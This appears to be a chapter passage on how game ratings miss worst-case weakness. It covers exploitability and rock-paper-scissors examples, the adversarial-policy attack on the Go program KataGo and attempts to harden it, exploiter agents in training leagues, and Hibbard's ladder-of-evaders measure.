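A rating summarises results against the opponents in a pool, so it measures average strength. A contestant can have a high rating and still lose almost every game to an opponent built to beat it. Its results against that opponent show its worst-case strength, which games against the pool may never have tested.

### Best responses and exploitability

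A best response to a contestant is the strategy that wins most often against it. The contestant's exploitability is how much better than even that strategy does against it. In a fair game, this is the strategy's win rate minus 50%.

Suppose three programs play rock-paper-scissors, with a coin toss deciding ties. A always plays paper. B plays rock 80% of the time, and paper and scissors 10% each. C picks at random. A beats B 85% of the time, and C wins half its games against either of them.

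| Program | Rating | Best response | Best response's win rate | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +86 | Always scissors | 100% | 50 points |
| C | 0 | Anything | 50% | 0 points |
| B | −86 | Always paper | 85% | 35 points |

A has the highest rating and is also the most exploitable. The pool's results don't show this because no program in it plays scissors often enough. Even Nash averaging would give A and C the same rating, since it accounts only for opponents already in the pool. If a fourth program that always plays scissors joins, the new program comes first in a balanced tournament and A drops from first to last.

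C can't exploit other players or be exploited by them. A is a much better choice than C against B, but C is better against an opponent who has studied A's games. So neither the rating nor the exploitability is the one correct measure of strength.

Nobody can calculate a best response exactly in large games such as Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) instead train an opponent against a fixed target and use its results to estimate how well a best response would do. The estimate is a lower bound, because a true best response would do at least as well as the trained opponent. A win therefore proves that the target has a weakness, but a loss may only mean that the opponent was trained badly.

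### The attack on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) give the clearest evidence that a very strong program can be highly exploitable. They targeted KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, which had learned mostly by playing itself. They trained a much smaller network, the attacker, against frozen copies of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network for its move in any position but couldn't see the network's weights.

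An untrained attacker would lose every game to KataGo and learn little. The attacker therefore trained first against an early, weak version of KataGo, and moved on to a stronger one each time it won often enough. Later stages kept the final version but let it search more before each move.

The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and this attacker lost its next 1,000 games.

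A second attacker, trained against the patched program, found a deeper weakness. The attacker lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

This attacker won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original version with 4,096 search steps per move, which Wang and colleagues estimate is much stronger than the best human players. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games with ten million steps per move, which would take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. With so few games, the margin of error runs from about 58% to 84%, but KataGo was probably losing most of the time.

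The attacker is nevertheless a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and it ranked at about novice level after more than 2,300 games on a public server. A Go expert on the team learned its strategy from the game records and used it to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone else. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

Two other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's weakness to some degree. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These win rates are low, but a novice would normally have no chance against either program. Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so the result doesn't show how exploitable programs for other games are.

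### Attempts to remove the weakness

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but it regained much of its success after further training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

One was an arms race, in which KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, a design that builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. In each case they trained a new attacker against the finished program:

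| Target | New attacker's win rate at 4,096 search steps | At 65,536 search steps |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after the nine-round arms race | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% |

All the attackers in the table used some version of the ring. Another attacker works differently. It tricks KataGo into needlessly giving away two stones, and it beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 search steps.

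The transformer result suggests that convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness. But it is poor evidence of how much compute an attack needs, because the target had received little training. The attacker's training, including the earlier training it built on, used 4.7 times as much compute as the target's.

The defences helped against attacks that KataGo had already seen. After the arms race, KataGo beat all the earlier attackers most of the time when it searched enough. But it seems to have learned particular versions of a threatened ring, whereas a human amateur can learn to recognise one in general.

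The arms race also seems to have reduced KataGo's ordinary playing strength. The original program beat the hardened one in 66% of games at 4,096 search steps, a rating lead of 115 points. An ordinary rating would therefore be higher for the version that is easier to exploit.

### A circle that the pool did not contain

An amateur beats the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateur. This large cyclic component didn't show up in the usual pool of people and ordinary Go programs because nobody there played like the attacker. A single scale could describe that pool's results well and still fail once the attacker joined.

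Self-play is unlikely to reveal such a circle. A program that practises against itself meets opponents with the same habits, so it doesn't learn to defend against dangerous rings if neither side builds them. The spinning-top picture described earlier predicts few circles among highly skilled players, but it doesn't rule out a strong, imperfect player losing to a weak specialist.

Adding one attacker to a large pool would not fix the ratings. Suppose KataGo is rated 1,000 points above 99 equally strong opponents. An attacker joins that wins 97% of its games against KataGo but loses 90% of its games against everyone else. If every pair plays the same number of games, KataGo's lead over the ordinary opponents falls to about 753 points, but it still comes first. The attacker ends up 364 points below those opponents, so the ratings predict that KataGo beats it 99.8% of the time.

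The fit gets that pair completely wrong because it has 99 other results for each of the two. The lower rating also worsens the predictions for KataGo's ordinary games. Publishing KataGo's original rating alongside its win rate against the attacker would be more informative.

### Strength against a fixed training budget

An opponent that keeps training has no fixed row in the win-rate matrix. Its chance of beating KataGo may be 0% this week and 90% next month, and an attacker trained against KataGo may be useless against another program. If we enter "the best attacker" as one contestant, each cell in its row describes a different program. Separate ratings for attack and defence, like those for setting and solving problems, would not fix this.

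Removing all limits on the attacker doesn't help either. With unlimited training and search, it could learn to play perfectly and would beat nearly every imperfect program nearly every time. Programs of very different quality would then all look equally exploitable.

One remedy is to give every attacker the same budget. Tseng and colleagues instead choose a win rate and define robustness as the least training compute needed to produce an attacker that reaches it. The attacker may not use more compute per move than its target. At a win rate of 50%, this minimum can't exceed the compute used to train the target, because a copy of the target would win half the games. Experiments can only give an upper limit on the minimum, since someone may find a way to train an attacker with less compute.

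A curve of win rate against budget gives more information than a single threshold. The two papers give enough results to sketch parts of two curves for targets using 4,096 search steps. Budget is measured in days of training on a V100, a type of graphics processor.

| Target | Attacker's training | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched KataGo, 2022 | 750 GPU-days | 64.6% | 104 points |
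| Patched KataGo, 2022 | 1,206 GPU-days | 94% | 478 points |
| Patched KataGo, 2022 | 2,223 GPU-days | 95.7% | 539 points |
| KataGo after the arms race | 1,401 GPU-days | 4% | −552 points |
| KataGo after the arms race | 7,337 GPU-days | 59% | 63 points |

Both targets are exploitable, but the arms race made the second substantially harder to beat. An attacker trained for about 1,200 GPU-days beat the 2022 version almost every time, while one with slightly more training hardly ever beat the hardened version. After the arms race, the least compute known to produce an attacker that wins most of its games was about ten times as much as before. The comparison is rough because the attackers had different starting points and training schedules. For example, the last thousand GPU-days against the 2022 version went mostly into beating it at higher levels of search, which may be why the curve flattens.

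The hardened version of KataGo is easier to exploit when it searches less. At 256 search steps, an attacker won over 60% of games against it after 500 GPU-days, less compute than the original attacker needed to learn to exploit the 2022 version. Any single number for robustness therefore depends on the chosen attacker's budget, the target's search and the win rate that counts as success. If two programs' curves cross, which one ranks as more robust also depends on those choices.

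The unit used for the attacker's compute budget also matters, because an attack measured as a share of the target's training compute looks smaller if the target took more compute to train. The second attacker used 14% of KataGo's training compute by Wang and colleagues' estimate but 10% by Tseng and colleagues', only because the two papers estimated KataGo's training compute differently.

### Exploiters as members of the pool

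Another remedy is to add trained attackers to the pool. The AlphaStar project did this when training its StarCraft II programs. Its league included exploiters, which were trained to find weaknesses in the other programs so that the main programs could learn to correct them. Wang and colleagues suggest that training with such a population may produce more robust programs than self-play, though it takes more computation.

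The method is fair only if equal effort goes into training exploiters against each contestant. If a laboratory uses 2,000 GPU-days to attack KataGo and none to attack its rival, the rival will look more robust because nobody has looked for its weaknesses. The ratings also depend on how many exploiters are added to the pool. Reporting each contestant's worst result against its exploiters separately from its average avoids having to choose that number. Even then, the exploiters have to be retrained whenever a contestant changes, because old ones may no longer work.

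### A fixed ladder of adversaries

All these remedies depend on how good the attackers are. *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes a measure that considers every possible adversary up to a given level of resources. It uses a game equivalent to matching pennies. In each round, an evader chooses 0 or 1 and the agent tries to predict the choice. Both know all the earlier rounds. The agent passes against an evader if, from some round on, it predicts every choice correctly.

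In the simpler version of the measure, level m of the ladder contains every evader with at most m internal states, and an evader remembers only its current state. The agent's score is the highest level at which it passes against every evader. An evader with one state can react only to the agent's last prediction, so level 1 has four evaders: always choose 0, always choose 1, copy the last prediction, and choose its opposite.

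An agent can pass this level by keeping a list of the four. Each round it predicts whatever the first evader on its list would choose, then crosses out every evader whose choice would have differed from the actual one. Suppose the real evader always does the opposite, and the prediction before the first round counts as 0:

| Round | Agent's prediction | Evader's choice | Evaders still on the list |
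|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Always 1, opposite |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Always 1, opposite |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | Opposite |
| 4 onwards | Correct | – | Opposite |

The same method works at any level because the number of evaders is always finite, but that number grows quickly. There are 4 possible sets of rules with one state, 256 with two and 46,656 with three, although some of these behave identically.

Every agent with finitely many states has a finite score, because an evader with enough states can simulate the agent, work out its next prediction and choose the opposite. Hibbard proves this, and also that for each level, some agent reaches it, so the scale has no top.

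The ladder also deals with adaptation, because any evader that could exploit an agent is already on it, at the level its resources require. There is no need to train an attacker for each agent. An agent's score doesn't depend on which other agents exist, so adding copies or new competitors doesn't change it. The scale also has a natural zero, for agents that fail at level 1.

The scale is only ordinal, so a difference of one level doesn't correspond to any particular win probability. The measure is also very strict. An agent that fails against a single one-state evader scores zero, even if it can predict almost every complicated one. A program that guesses at random would also never pass, although no opponent can exploit it in this game. The ladder rewards finding patterns in an opponent's play, which is a different ability from avoiding patterns in one's own.

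The scores also depend on how the levels are defined. In the other version of Hibbard's measure, each level corresponds to a function in a list, which limits how much computing time an evader may use as the game goes on. Hibbard suggests starting with 100 constant limits, followed by 100 that grow in proportion to the number of rounds. An agent that can handle evaders using up to 50 steps per round played so far, but no more, would be at level 150. If the list began with 1,000 constant limits, the same agent would be at level 1,050.

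Such a change alters the agents' numbers but not their order. Other changes can alter the order too. An agent may do well against evaders with little memory and badly against evaders with little computing time, so a ladder based on memory and one based on time can rank two agents differently. Hibbard also mentions less strict versions, such as letting an agent pass if it predicts correctly in a fixed share of rounds, set above half. This would allow occasional mistakes, but someone would have to choose the share.

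The measure is even harder to apply to a real AI system. However many correct predictions an outside observer sees, they can't prove that there will be no more mistakes, and there are soon too many evaders to test them all. An evaluator could test a sample from each level, but the sample might miss the one evader that exploits the system.

<!-- Note for the editor: Alexander and Hibbard (2021) is left out, because the researcher's question about whether that paper may be used is still open. If it may, it belongs after the paragraph on levels 150 and 1,050. -->
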